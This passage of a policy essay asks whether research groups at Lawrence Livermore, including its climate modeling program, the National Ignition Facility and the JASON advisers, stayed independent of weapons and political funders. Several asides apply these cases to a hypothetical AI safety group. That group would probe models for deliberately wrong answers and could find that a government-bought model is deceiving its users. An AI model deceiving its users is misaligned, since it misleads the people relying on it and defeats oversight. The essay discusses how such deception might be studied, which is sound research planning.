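People outside Livermore make most of the important decisions. An international panel oversees the experiments. Each modeling group decides how to build its model and finds the money to run it, and the IPCC draws its own conclusions from the results. Livermore's program helps set the data standards, writes software, stores a copy of the data and studies how well the models match observations. The Energy Department's civilian Office of Science pays for this work. Livermore's scientists have influence as experts, and one of them, Paul Durack, joined the panel that helps coordinate CMIP. But the laboratory's managers can't cancel an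 experiment or remove a model that performs badly.

They can't withdraw the data either. For the round that supported the IPCC's 2007 report, modeling groups sent their output to Livermore, which distributed it. Later rounds produced too much data for one site, so the organizers spread it across the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of computers in several countries. If Livermore switched off its servers, downloads would be slower and less reliable, but most of the data would survive elsewhere.

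The United States has benefited from this arrangement. Harvey reports that American groups contributed about one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data to the last major round and gained access to about 15 petabytes.

### Ben Santer and the 1995 assessment

Ben Santer joined Livermore in 1992 to evaluate climate models. He became known for "fingerprint" studies, which look for patterns of change that natural causes can't explain. For example, a brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, while extra carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the upper part. The climate scientist Suki Manabe predicted the carbon dioxide pattern in 1967.

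In a simplified version of the method, a scientist first calculates how strongly the observed changes resemble the predicted pattern. The scientist then does the same for long simulations without human influence, to see how often the pattern appears by chance. Suppose the observations score 0.30, while the natural simulations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.08. The observed score is

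0.30 / 0.08 = 3.75

standard deviations from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. The scientist can take the natural simulations from the many models in the comparison archive, which means the result needn't depend on one laboratory's model.

Santer was the lead author of the chapter that produced the best-known sentence in the IPCC's second assessment, completed in 1995: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." In the Carbon Brief interview *Prof Ben Santer*, he recalls that the Global Climate Coalition, a group of energy companies and trade associations, attacked both the IPCC and him personally. Other groups with fossil-fuel money did the same, as did some members of Congress, including Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican. Critics accused Santer of improperly changing the chapter after its review. He had revised it in response to comments,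 and the IPCC's leaders said its rules allowed this.

The attacks came from outside the laboratory, and Livermore kept Santer on for another 25 years. He won one of the Energy Department's main science awards in 2002. The laboratory also publicized his achievements, for example in *Santer to receive honorary graduate degree from the University of East Anglia*, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to distance itself from him.

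### The 2017 dispute over satellite temperatures

The pressure on Santer during President Trump's first term was more serious because it came from the department that paid him. Scott Pruitt, Trump's nominee to run the Environmental Protection Agency, told the Senate that satellite records showed no significant warming since 1998. Santer and his colleagues published a paper in 2017 showing that this was wrong. The claim was wrong even when the record started in 1998, an unusually warm year that makes later warming look smaller.

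According to Santer, the Energy Department complained to Livermore's director after the *Washington Post* covered the paper. The director then called Santer to a meeting and told him that the administration could cut the money for his research and for the whole laboratory. The administration later cut the funding for his group's fingerprint research. Santer reduced his paid hours so that younger colleagues could continue the work.

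Santer believes the paper directly caused the cut. He may be right, but we have only his account, and the administration wanted to cut climate research generally, so he might have lost the money anyway. The meeting is more troubling than the cut because, if Santer remembers it correctly, the department made the director aware that one awkward paper could put the whole laboratory's budget at risk. The paper still came out, and Santer didn't retract it or stop speaking publicly.

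### The invitation to Steven Koonin

Santer eventually broke with Livermore over a seminar. The laboratory invited Steven Koonin, a physicist at New York University, to speak on May 27, 2021, about his new book, *Unsettled*. Koonin had been an Energy Department official under President Obama and had chaired JASON, a group of scientists that advises defense agencies. He accepts that people affect the climate but argues that the science is too uncertain to support many of the claims made about it.

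Santer (2021) objected to Livermore's invitation to Koonin in a public statement, *Climate Denialism Has No Place at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*. He said that Koonin wasn't a climate scientist, that Livermore would be helping to spread incorrect views, and that the invitation would make it harder for the laboratory to hire good people. He also said that climate scientists already discussed uncertainty openly. He had raised his concerns with the laboratory's managers and found their response inadequate, so he decided to have no affiliation with Livermore after retiring that September.

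In Gizmodo's *Top Climate Scientist Blasts Government Lab After Denier Invited to Speak*, a Livermore spokesperson replied that "differing technical opinions are part of the scientific process." The spokesperson added that the laboratory had always invited speakers who disagreed with its staff, that an invitation wasn't an endorsement, and that Livermore stood by its climate research.

The laboratory has the better argument about the invitation. A research institution that turned away critics would be less open, and the seminar didn't stop anyone from publishing. Santer's stronger point was that climate scientists should have ample opportunity to correct a misleading talk. Don Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist who used to work at Livermore, explained that this mattered especially there because most of the laboratory's work is on nuclear weapons. It therefore has many good physicists who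 don't know the details of atmospheric science and might find a misleading argument reasonable.

The weapons mission probably affected the climate group most clearly by leaving it a small minority among scientists with other expertise. An AI safety group might be similarly outnumbered by weapons physicists who use AI models every day but have never studied how models deceive people.

The White House is unlikely to have been behind the invitation, since President Biden had taken office four months earlier.

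### Requested and enacted cuts

In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed much deeper cuts to climate research. The Energy Department's figures come from its *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2026 Congressional Justification* and *Biological and Environmental Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The 2027 House figure comes from Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026).

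| Fiscal year | Earth system modeling | All Earth and environmental research |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $109.3 million | $369.2 million |
| 2026, requested | $30.0 million | $87.8 million |
| 2026, enacted | $118.5 million | $430.0 million |
| 2027, requested | $29.0 million | $89.4 million |
| 2027, House committee | no separate figure | $370.1 million |

The administration asked Congress to cut modeling funding by 73 percent for 2026, but Congress increased it by 8 percent. According to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026), the explanatory statements accompanying the final law also protected the department's Earth and environmental research. The administration then asked for a 76 percent cut for 2027. The House committee's bill would cut the wider program by 14 percent, to roughly its 2025 level, and the committee expressed support for the modeling work.

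The requested cuts were deeper than they look, because the $29 million for modeling in 2027 would also have to cover whatever remained of the department's separate programs in atmospheric research, environmental science and data management.

These figures cover every laboratory and university the program supports and don't show how much Livermore's comparison group would get. But the 2027 request would cut the whole program by 79 percent, so the group would very likely lose funding too.

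### What the department did with the money it had

Congress protected the amount of money better than the subject of the research. In its 2026 budget request, the department wrote that any E3SM activities "involving climate are terminated." This sentence is in the column on 2025 spending, which Congress had already approved, so it seems to describe what the department was doing with existing money, although Undark's *Earth Models Can Predict the Planet's Future, But Not Their Own* treated it as a proposal.

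The department's account of 2026 is similar. Congress raised funding for atmospheric research from $28.7 million to $39.5 million, yet the department wrote that the program would close out most of its research that year. It said the enlarged modeling budget would pay for detailed regional models of energy and the environment, with AI methods that would support the Genesis Mission. The department was most interested in forecasts for periods of weeks to years, which are shorter than the decades over which climate change happens.

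Officials write these documents partly to please the White House, so they may exaggerate how much the research has changed. Climate is also hard to remove from a model of the Earth. Yi Yao, a researcher in Zurich who used E3SM to study how irrigation affects heat and humidity, told Undark that the atmosphere is too important to the system to exclude. Scientists may have continued much of the same work under different names.

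Still, if the department's description is accurate, E3SM has bent in the sense used here, because its sponsor changed the model's purpose without a reason based on scientific findings. But the new purposes were energy and AI, and a civilian office made the change.

The administration also tried to control what scientists called their work. In May 2025 a local newspaper reported that an internal Livermore publication had told staff about an order to remove or reword certain phrases, including "climate change", on web pages and in other public communications. The laboratory declined to comment on the report when Undark asked. It also declined to offer interviews about E3SM.

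### The program and the current round

On August 25, 2025, PCMDI listed 16 project staff at Livermore, including Durack. By March 2026 he was working for a state government agency in Western Australia. He told Harvey that American leadership of CMIP had been "quite diminished" over the previous year. One departure doesn't show that the group is collapsing, and the laboratory hasn't said how many others have left or why.

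Livermore's role in the current round, CMIP7, was also uncertain in March. The Energy Department has usually contributed fewer simulations than the three other American modeling centers, so losing its simulations might not matter much, but losing its data services would matter more. Harvey couldn't establish whether the department would provide those services, and a Livermore spokesperson said he couldn't answer because several staff members were out of the office.

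CMIP7 will take several years, so the department could still take part, though the project will go ahead either way. If the department doesn't store the new data, American researchers will have to get it from abroad, and Durack pointed out that this would make it harder to build AI tools with it. That would conflict with the administration's aim of using AI in almost all of its research.

### Whether the weapons mission was the main threat

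If the weapons mission were the main threat, climate research should have been safer at civilian institutions. It wasn't. CMIP's three other American modeling centers belong to civilian agencies or depend on them for money, and they were in at least as much trouble:

- The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs one of the centers, lost more than 2,000 employees in 2025, including some of its modeling experts.
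- The White House withheld money for NASA's science missions in February 2026, even though Congress had approved it.
- The White House announced in December 2025 that it intended to dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado.

Waldman (2026) reports in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center* that a judge ruled against the plan to dismantle the Colorado center, but that the damage may already have been done. By August an environmental group was suing to block the center's closure, according to Kusnetz (2026) in *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*. Livermore's program had at least faced no public plan to close it.

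The pressure over wording also extended beyond weapons laboratories. During Trump's first term, an official at Pacific Northwest, an Office of Science laboratory, asked an ecologist to remove references to climate change from a grant proposal, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Energy Agency Asked Scientists to Scrub References to Climate Change*. In Trump's second term, the Energy Department's renewable energy office told staff to avoid the phrase, according to an internal email described in WBHM's *Energy Dept. tells employees not to use words including 'climate change'*. The department denies giving any such order.

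The White House said it cut climate research because it wanted to stop paying for "climate change and Green New Scam research." A need to pay for weapons probably doesn't explain the cut. The 2027 request would raise the department's defense spending by $7.3 billion, from $34.1 billion to $41.4 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The proposed cut to modeling, about $90 million, would cover only 1.2 percent of that increase.

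The government can also use its authority to dispute findings it doesn't like. In July 2025 the Energy Department published a review of climate science by five authors, including Koonin. Santer says the review cited a 2023 paper of his as finding no human fingerprint in atmospheric temperatures, when the paper had reported the clearest one yet. Anyone could check this because the paper was public, but if it had been classified, Santer couldn't have corrected the department publicly.

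CMIP, the international project, does much better on the four tests than Livermore's part in it. Many governments pay for CMIP, an international panel oversees its experiments, anyone can read the results, and no single country can end it. The Livermore group gets almost all its money from one American office, which can close the group or give it different work, and can do some of this without waiting for Congress.

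AI safety researchers could copy much of this design. Groups in several countries could use the same questions to run the probe for deliberately wrong answers on different models, and deposit the results in a common format. If the United States stopped paying for Livermore's part, the other groups could carry on. This would work for public models and ordinary questions, but not for tests of weapons knowledge, whose results the groups couldn't safely share.

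Livermore has a good record of leaving its climate scientists alone, but this is only modest evidence of how it would treat an AI safety group, because the weapons program would have more reason to take over AI safety research. NNSA has little need for forecasts of rainfall decades from now, but it already uses AI models and needs to know when they are wrong.

Livermore's status as a weapons laboratory did have some drawbacks. The limits on foreign citizens' access are awkward for a program that works with modelers around the world, although the modelers can exchange data online. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) described these limits before they became law.

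The position of the laboratory's director may be the more serious problem. When the Energy Department complained about Santer's paper, the director had to protect a very large weapons budget that a small climate group had put at risk. The director of a civilian laboratory also depends on the department, but would usually have less to lose. If an AI safety group at Livermore showed that a model the government had just bought was deceiving its users, the laboratory's director might have to hold a similar meeting.

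## Is the National Ignition Facility for weapons or for energy?

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore's giant fusion laser, is mainly a weapons facility, although its supporters have often described it as a step toward clean energy. The nuclear weapons program funds it, whereas the laboratory's genome and climate programs had civilian sponsors. Its results also matter to astronomers and to companies that want to build fusion power plants, but these groups have little say in what it does.

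### How the laser works

NIF fills a building the size of a football stadium and focuses 192 laser beams on a target measured in millimeters. The target is usually a small metal cylinder containing a capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The beams heat the inner wall of the cylinder until it gives off X-rays, which burn away the outside of the capsule. The material flying outward pushes the rest inward, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. If the capsule collapses evenly enough, the hydrogen at its center starts to fuse into helium and release neutrons. The helium heats the surrounding fuel, so that it fuses too. At NIF, "ignition" now usually means a shot that releases more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target.

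Hydrogen bombs also get energy from fusion, but they need a fission bomb to start it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Does a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Mean for Energy Production* explains. The Department of Energy told Congress in its 2015 budget request that a nuclear weapon produces more than 99 percent of its energy while its materials are at pressures above a million atmospheres. Because the United States no longer tests its weapons, scientists use NIF to create such pressures in tiny samples and check their computer codes' predictions against the results. They also use the neutrons from ignition shots to test whether weapon parts would survive a nearby nuclear explosion.

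A power-plant designer needs some of the same knowledge. One common problem is mix, in which bits of the capsule's shell get into the fuel and cool it. Anyone who wants more fusion from each shot has to reduce mix, whatever the fusion is for.

### How close NIF is to producing power

In December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The target gain, or fusion energy divided by laser energy, was about 1.5. But the laser had drawn roughly 300 megajoules of electricity, and the fusion energy was only about 1 percent of that. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), a paper on a machine planned by the company Pacific Fusion, makes a similar comparison and puts NIF's "facility gain" at 0.016.

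On April 7, 2025, the facility produced its highest yield to date, 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light. That is a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026).

A power plant would have to turn fusion energy into electricity and use some of it to run the laser. It breaks even when

gain × laser efficiency × generating efficiency = 1

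If a future laser turned 10 percent of its electricity into light, and the plant turned 40 percent of the fusion energy into electricity, the gain would have to be 25 just to power the laser, and much higher to leave electricity to sell. NIF's laser is less than 1 percent efficient, so it would need a gain of about 370 to power itself.

Weapons research and energy research both need ignition, but their requirements begin to differ after that. A weapons scientist testing a warhead material needs one intense burst of neutrons, however much electricity it takes, and so has little reason to mind that NIF's designers didn't try to make the laser efficient. A power plant needs to produce several bursts every second for years, using cheap targets.

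### What officials told different audiences

NIF was Livermore's share of the 1990s stockpile stewardship plan. Construction finished in 2009, years late and far over budget, at a total cost of about $3.5 billion according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *FAQs*.

The Department of Energy's budget requests to Congress justify NIF almost entirely by its value for weapons. The 2015 request said the fusion program supplied the data to check weapons codes "without underground testing". The 2027 request, in *Weapons Activities*, again places the program in the weapons account and says it will "support today's deterrent" and meet future deterrent needs.

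The public has heard more about the facility's potential for energy than about its weapons work. *The National Ignition Facility (NIF)*, the abstract of a talk from around the time the laser opened, presents it as a path to a power plant that would be "inherently safe" and free of carbon emissions. Scientists outside the weapons program have heard more about its use for studying the interiors of stars and planets, whose pressures and temperatures few other machines can reproduce.

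NIF's first ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition. Pacific Fusion's paper finds that the early shots fell below the 95 percent confidence band of a 1990 forecast, while the later successes were close to the forecast. Physicists argued for years about why the early shots fell short. In August 2022, less than four months before NIF achieved ignition, McCall (2022), who worked at Los Alamos, still called ignition "elusive" in *Cloud and Microjet Mix* and suggested that material thrown off the inside of the shell was spoiling the fuel.

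The missed ignition goal hurt the case for energy much more than the case for weapons. A shot that doesn't ignite is nearly useless as evidence that a power plant is possible, but it can still show how a metal behaves under great pressure. In fiscal year 2013 NIF became a user facility for stockpile work, basic science and other national security research. Its annual shots then rose from 191 in fiscal year 2014 to 356 in 2015.

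When the Energy Department announced the ignition result in December 2022, officials spoke about both national defense and clean power. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said a power plant was probably still decades away. News coverage still concentrated on energy, and it is hard to blame the officials for that.

The emphasis still depends on the audience. In April 2026 NNSA (2026) announced an upgrade that will raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. It justified the project by the need to assess and modernize the nuclear stockpile and did not list energy as a purpose. Less than two months later, Livermore sent Budil, its director, and the head of its fusion energy institute to a public event on fusion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) introduced the event by asking whether the energy that powers the stars "could also power your home", though the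 council, not Livermore, presumably wrote that line.

Scientists who use the laser get a fuller account. In *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), a talk at their February 2026 meeting, NIF's director described new projects on white dwarf stars and the gas around black holes, as well as a shot to help certify the W87-1, a warhead still in development. On October 1, 2025, researchers used that 3.6-megajoule fusion shot to expose plutonium from an old warhead core and a newly made one to neutrons. The director's priorities for the next decade include higher yields and closing gaps in what scientists can test for the stockpile, but not a power plant.

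### Who pays and who gets the shots

In fiscal year 2026, Livermore received $518 million from the weapons account for inertial fusion, the kind NIF does, and $13.4 million from the Office of Science's fusion energy program, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026). The weapons account supplied about 39 times as much. Under the 2027 request, the Office of Science funding would rise to $18.1 million, while NIF's upgrade alone would receive $84 million from the weapons account.

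The division of shots is less lopsided. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* gives the totals for fiscal year 2016:

| Purpose | Shots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related physics | 165 | 40% |
| Fusion | 146 | 35% |
| Basic science | 38 | 9% |
| New experimental capabilities | 35 | 8% |
| Other national security work | 33 | 8% |

None of the four programs that share the National Ignition Facility's laser time is for energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Governance Plan* counts the fusion shots as part of stockpile stewardship, along with the weapons-related physics, so about three-quarters of the shots that year were for the weapons program. The other national security work included tests for the Navy of how radiation affects materials in strategic weapons systems, according to Newswise's *National Ignition Facility tops 400 shots in FY16*.

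Basic science has since received fewer shots. Its program, Discovery Science, had 44 in fiscal year 2015. It now has a nominal allocation of 18 a year, with 16 planned for 2027, according to Gatu Johnson (2026), in *NIF User Group Meeting and Discussion*. Repairs will reduce every program's shots by about 10 percent over four years, so the drop from 18 to 16 is not a sign of bias against basic science. The larger drop since 2015 is harder to interpret without knowing how many shots the other programs now get.

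Gatu Johnson, an MIT physicist who chairs the user group, told members that Discovery Science was "highly unlikely" to get its own ignition shots over the next few years. She advised them to look to "ride along" by adding measurements to an ignition shot that another program is paying for. Astrophysicists can learn a lot this way, but they have to accept a target and date that the other program chose for its own purposes.

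Expert panels review proposals for all four programs. The Discovery Science panel judges them on scientific merit. The other panels judge how likely a team is to achieve its scientific, technical and program objectives, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Individuals, Committees, and Programs*. NIF's director turns the recommendations into a yearly plan, and the laboratory's director delivers it to NNSA. Outside scientists can therefore choose the best experiments within their allocation but don't decide its size.

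The allocation also depends on the weapons budget. In a call for experiments starting in fiscal year 2022, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that it might reduce the time for Discovery Science if Congress significantly cut the laboratory's fusion program.

Even the weapons program can't always get the money it wants. When debris damaged the laser's final optics, Brunton blamed delays in funding for refurbishment. To limit the damage, the laboratory reduced the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules, which affected everyone who needed a powerful shot.

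### What happened to the power-plant program

Livermore once planned a power plant called Laser Inertial Fusion Energy, or LIFE. Its designers began work in the late 2000s and hoped to have a first plant running in the 2020s. They expected NIF to reach ignition soon and planned a more efficient laser that would fire about 15 times a second. At that rate, the laser would have fired as many shots in 28 seconds as NIF did in all of fiscal year 2016, when it fired 417. The plant would have needed more than a million targets a day, each cheap enough to destroy for the small amount of electricity it would produce.

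NIF missed its deadline, and Livermore shut LIFE down within about two years, while NIF kept operating on hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The obvious explanation is that LIFE depended on ignition and NIF's main customer didn't. A power plant based on a target that wouldn't ignite was a poor investment, so ending LIFE was reasonable even for people who cared only about energy.

The government had no large civilian program that could have taken LIFE over. In 2013 a National Research Council panel advised it to start a coordinated program on inertial fusion energy once NIF achieved ignition. The Office of Science roughly followed this advice in December 2023, a year after the successful shot, when it announced a small energy research effort of $42 million over four years for three research centers, one of them led by Livermore.

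Livermore has since created the Livermore Institute for Fusion Technology to work with universities and companies on fusion power. Vincent Tang, who heads the laboratory's laser programs, said the institute "formalizes our lab's commitment to making fusion energy a reality" (Evangelista, 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*). Inertia, a private company, opened its headquarters in the city of Livermore in July 2026 (Strzemp, 2026, *Fusion energy company opens research HQ in Livermore*). One of its founders is Annie Kritcher, who led the design of the 2022 experiment. If laser fusion ever produces commercial power, it will probably come from companies like Inertia, using knowledge from the weapons program.

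Private money doesn't necessarily keep fusion civilian, however. In August 2026, NNSA signed an agreement to collaborate with Pacific Fusion, which was starting to build a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque (NNSA 2026). Scientists could use the company's machine to expose weapon components to conditions like those of a nuclear explosion, according to Business Report's *A new mission for fusion*. The company wants its machine to produce more energy than it consumes, but it may have a customer for weapons research long before it can sell electricity.

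### How secrecy held back laser fusion

Livermore physicists began studying laser fusion in the early 1960s. The Atomic Energy Commission classified most of the work because the physics resembled that of hydrogen bombs. In 1972 it let John Nuckolls and his colleagues publish the basic idea of compressing fuel with lasers, which they described using direct drive, where the beams strike the fuel capsule itself. Most of the research on indirect drive, the X-ray method that NIF normally uses, stayed secret for another two decades.

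Classification divided American researchers. The University of Rochester could build a large open program around direct drive, but a professor without a clearance couldn't check the method Livermore considered most promising. Livermore's scientists couldn't explain that method at an open conference or correct mistakes about it in a journal.

Secrecy rules also constrained private researchers. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had advised the commission, wanted to develop laser fusion at KMS Fusion, a company in Michigan. The commission regarded his ideas as secret and let the company continue only under government security rules, though KMS was using its own money. The rules limited whom the company could hire and what it could tell investors, but in 1974 KMS still became the first to produce fusion neutrons by compressing a capsule with a laser.

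The secrecy was sometimes hard to defend. In 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov visited American laboratories and described a way to compress fusion fuel with X-rays. US officials classified what he said, although the Soviet Union already knew it. Researchers in Japan and Germany later published work on similar targets, while Americans who knew more had to keep quiet.

In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary declassified most of the research on indirect drive. American scientists could then discuss NIF's targets openly and work on them with foreign colleagues. The delay caused by the earlier secrecy is hard to estimate, because ignition also needed a very large laser, and nobody had one until 2009. Secrecy probably hindered outside criticism and the training of students more than it delayed the first successful shot.

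Civilian designers can read about the record fusion shots, but some of the most useful evidence is still secret. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Livermore and Los Alamos ran a program called Halite-Centurion, which used X-rays from underground nuclear explosions to compress fusion capsules. The results could help show how much energy a power plant's laser needs, but most remain classified because they might reveal information about weapons. Many of the weapons codes are also closed, as are details of how thermonuclear weapons work and some of the data from NIF shots on weapon materials.

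### A cover story or a subsidy?

Opponents of nuclear weapons have long argued that the promise of energy makes a weapons program attractive to people who would otherwise object to it. The budget supports this argument, as does the fact that the laser survived its failure to reach ignition while the LIFE energy project did not. The weapons case is also getting stronger. *Inertial Confinement Fusion*, a report by Heinrichs, Creedon and Remler for the conservative Hudson Institute, calls investment in laser fusion and related methods "a crucial imperative" for deterring nuclear-armed rivals, especially China.

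Energy was an exaggerated selling point for NIF, but it wasn't a "cover", because officials didn't hide the facility's weapons purpose. *National Ignition Facility tops 400 shots*, a 2016 press release, calls stockpile stewardship NIF's "chief mission". Livermore's public question-and-answer page describes the laser as a cornerstone of the same program.

Supporters can reply that the weapons budget paid for science that no civilian agency would have funded, which is very likely true of NIF. In fiscal year 2025 Livermore received $433 million for inertial fusion from the weapons account, while the Office of Science had about $790 million for its entire national fusion program. Running NIF would have taken more than half of that budget, and most civilian fusion researchers preferred magnetic machines. A civilian sponsor might also have given up after 2012. The weapons program could wait ten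 years for ignition because it was getting other useful data.

Tang describes a "virtuous circle" in which basic research with the laboratory's lasers benefits national security and technology. This is partly right, since the same measurement of a material under pressure can improve models of both planets and warheads. The weapons budget also paid for an important result for energy researchers, but they would have designed a different research program. Even with much less money, a civilian program could have studied the efficient lasers and cheap targets that a power plant needs and NIF doesn't.

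On the four tests, NIF looks very different from the genome project. The weapons account pays for nearly everything, and the laser could not run without it. NNSA and the laboratory set most of the questions, while outside scientists choose a few experiments on merit. Anyone can read the main fusion results and most of the basic science, but not all the weapons work. NNSA or Congress could close the laser, and Livermore's managers ended LIFE. A weapons program could also cut the time for astrophysics without breaking a promise, because the promise depends on the budget.

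NIF didn't bend toward a national-security mission, because it was a weapons facility from the beginning. LIFE is a closer parallel to an AI safety program, and weapons work didn't take it over either. It closed because no sponsor wanted a power plant enough to keep paying after a failure. One instrument can serve two aims well while both need the same experiments, but when they need different ones, the main funder decides which to run.

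The group with the probe would be in a similar position on one of NNSA's large computers. It might get regular time for small models, awarded fairly by other scientists, but no time of its own for the largest ones. It could still record a large model's activations while weapons scientists used the model for their own work. This would take few extra resources and might produce good data on how the model makes mistakes. The group would learn much less about deception, because the weapons scientists would have chosen the model and all the questions.

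## Can outside scientists advise defense agencies independently when those agencies pay them?

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, often on secret work. Its members have reviewed much of what the weapons laboratories do, including the National Ignition Facility. Defense, energy and intelligence agencies pay for most of its studies, but the group has still told several of them things they didn't want to hear. The agencies have sometimes kept its reports from the public.

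### Members, money and summer studies

JASON's members choose new members. In 2002 they wanted people with a significant research record, a tenured post at a research university and time for a long session every summer, according to a news story reposted by Information Security News. Theoretical physicists have always been the largest group. *JASON Report*, a 2024 talk by Kemp, Prince and colleagues, describes very long appointments, which let the group remember old problems and how people solved them. Members hold security clearances.

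JASON's members do most of their work in the summer. Officials and laboratory scientists brief them, and they split into small teams and write reports. In 1994 the group took up 25 topics, according to *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Its topics have included missile defense, the census, crop forecasts and whales.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, handles administration for the JASON advisory panel. One agency holds a main contract with MITRE, and any other agency can order a study under it, as an official explained to Aftergood (2019) in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*.

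The sums are small. In 2002 the group had 50 members and received $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated*. That is $75,000 per member, including travel and administration costs. By 2017 the contract brought MITRE about $6 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 18*. A professor who annoys a sponsor may lose a summer's pay but keeps a tenured job, and so risks much less than a Livermore scientist who annoys NNSA.

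The sponsors normally choose the questions, with exceptions such as a 2020 study the members assigned themselves on how universities could reopen their laboratories during the pandemic.

Sponsors also decide whether reports are released. About half of the reports are unclassified, but that doesn't make them public. In 2019 the Agriculture Department refused to release an unclassified report on forecasting crops because it considered the report part of its internal deliberations, though FAS has since obtained it. When someone requested an unclassified 2018 report on satellites under the Freedom of Information Act, the government responded by classifying it.

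### Unwelcome advice

In March 1967 four members wrote a report, secret until 2002, on using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They found that the weapons would do little against scattered forces, and that American troops would suffer terribly if the other side used them too. A defense consultant who worked with the group recalled that talk of using the weapons stopped afterwards. The four were independent of the Pentagon, but they weren't neutral. Steven Weinberg, one of the four, later admitted that they had expected these conclusions from the beginning, and that he wouldn't have helped otherwise.

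The 1995 study of nuclear testing came while the government was deciding whether a test-ban treaty should still allow very small explosions, as some defense officials wanted. Veteran weapon designers from the laboratories worked on the study alongside the professors. They concluded that the country could be confident in its existing weapons without testing them. They also found little value in tests too small to start the fusion reaction that boosts a weapon's first stage. President Clinton endorsed a complete ban that month.

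The study probably helped Clinton, as did the laboratory directors' assurances. JASON also supported stockpile stewardship, so the study harmed the laboratories less than it might seem.

JASON had backed the National Ignition Facility in the 1990s as part of that program. In 2005 NNSA asked the group to assess the plan for reaching ignition by 2010, and its members judged that early success was possible but unlikely. NNSA kept to its schedule anyway, and the laser didn't reach ignition until 2022.

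In 2006 JASON reviewed the laboratories' estimate that most plutonium cores, or pits, would last at least 85 years, and found that the pits in most types of weapon had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. NNSA wanted to build a new warhead at the time, and FAS argued that the finding weakened the case for it. Congress stopped funding the warhead the following year, though many members also doubted the need for it on other grounds.

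JASON's advice seems to have mattered most when a president or Congress could use it to overrule an agency. NNSA could ignore the warning about ignition because nobody above it wanted to change the plan.

Sometimes the members reject the question. Around 2003 the group agreed to suggest changes to the Navy's sonar signals that would stop whales from stranding, but then reported that this was impossible because scientists didn't yet know how the sonar harmed the animals.

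### The break with DARPA in 2002

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for risky new technology, had funded much of JASON's work for 42 years. In late 2001 it insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The members refused because they decided the three didn't meet their standards. DARPA canceled the contract, and a spokesperson complained that too many of the group's members were physicists, according to Physics Today's *JASON courts new sponsor after DARPA cancels contract*.

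DARPA may have been right about the physicists, since computing had become very important to the military. But if a sponsor can add three members this year, it could add ten the next. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, argued in a letter published by AIP that the group's autonomy depends on choosing its own members.

DARPA had been supplying $1.5 million of JASON's $3.75 million in funding, or 40 percent. It also held the main contract, so the other agencies' money was at risk too. Within months JASON had a new contract with the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA. Physics Today's *JASON back in business with new defense contract* reported that the group would start with aerospace and fuel-cell problems. The members kept control of who joined only because another official in the same department was willing to fund the group.

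### The Pentagon's second attempt in 2019

In November 2018 the Pentagon began a competition for the next five-year contract. It canceled the competition on March 28, 2019, three days before the existing contract expired. It offered instead to pay for a single study, under terms that would have kept other agencies from ordering their own. The responsible office refused to discuss the decision with Aftergood. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOD Advisory Panel Disbanded*, press reports attributed the cancellation to a desire to save money and a dislike of the open-ended contract.

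Cost is a weak explanation. The contract was worth about $6 million a year, some of it paid by other agencies, while the Pentagon was spending more than $600 billion a year. The Pentagon's motives remain unclear, but nobody has produced evidence that it was punishing JASON for a particular report.

JASON would have run out of money at the end of April, according to WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. NNSA, which had JASON studies in progress, gave the group a contract that lasted until the end of January 2020 (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, 2019). Although JASON had created difficulties for NNSA's warhead plans, the agency evidently found its advice useful. FAS reported that members of both parties in Congress protested that the Pentagon's decision to end its contract could damage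 national security.

That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to take JASON back. The *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019) added that the new contract should be open to other agencies, as before. In the meantime, NNSA extended its own contract with the group, according to Defense Daily. According to a December 2020 account by FAS, the Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget, so the House added $3 million for overhead.

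Both times JASON survived because somebody else in the government wanted its advice.

### Plutonium and JASON's position in 2026

MITRE was still running JASON in 2026. Public sources don't make clear which agency now holds the main contract, but NNSA is still an important customer. A federal law summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 10 Armed Forces* requires NNSA to try to arrange a JASON assessment of plutonium aging by 2030.

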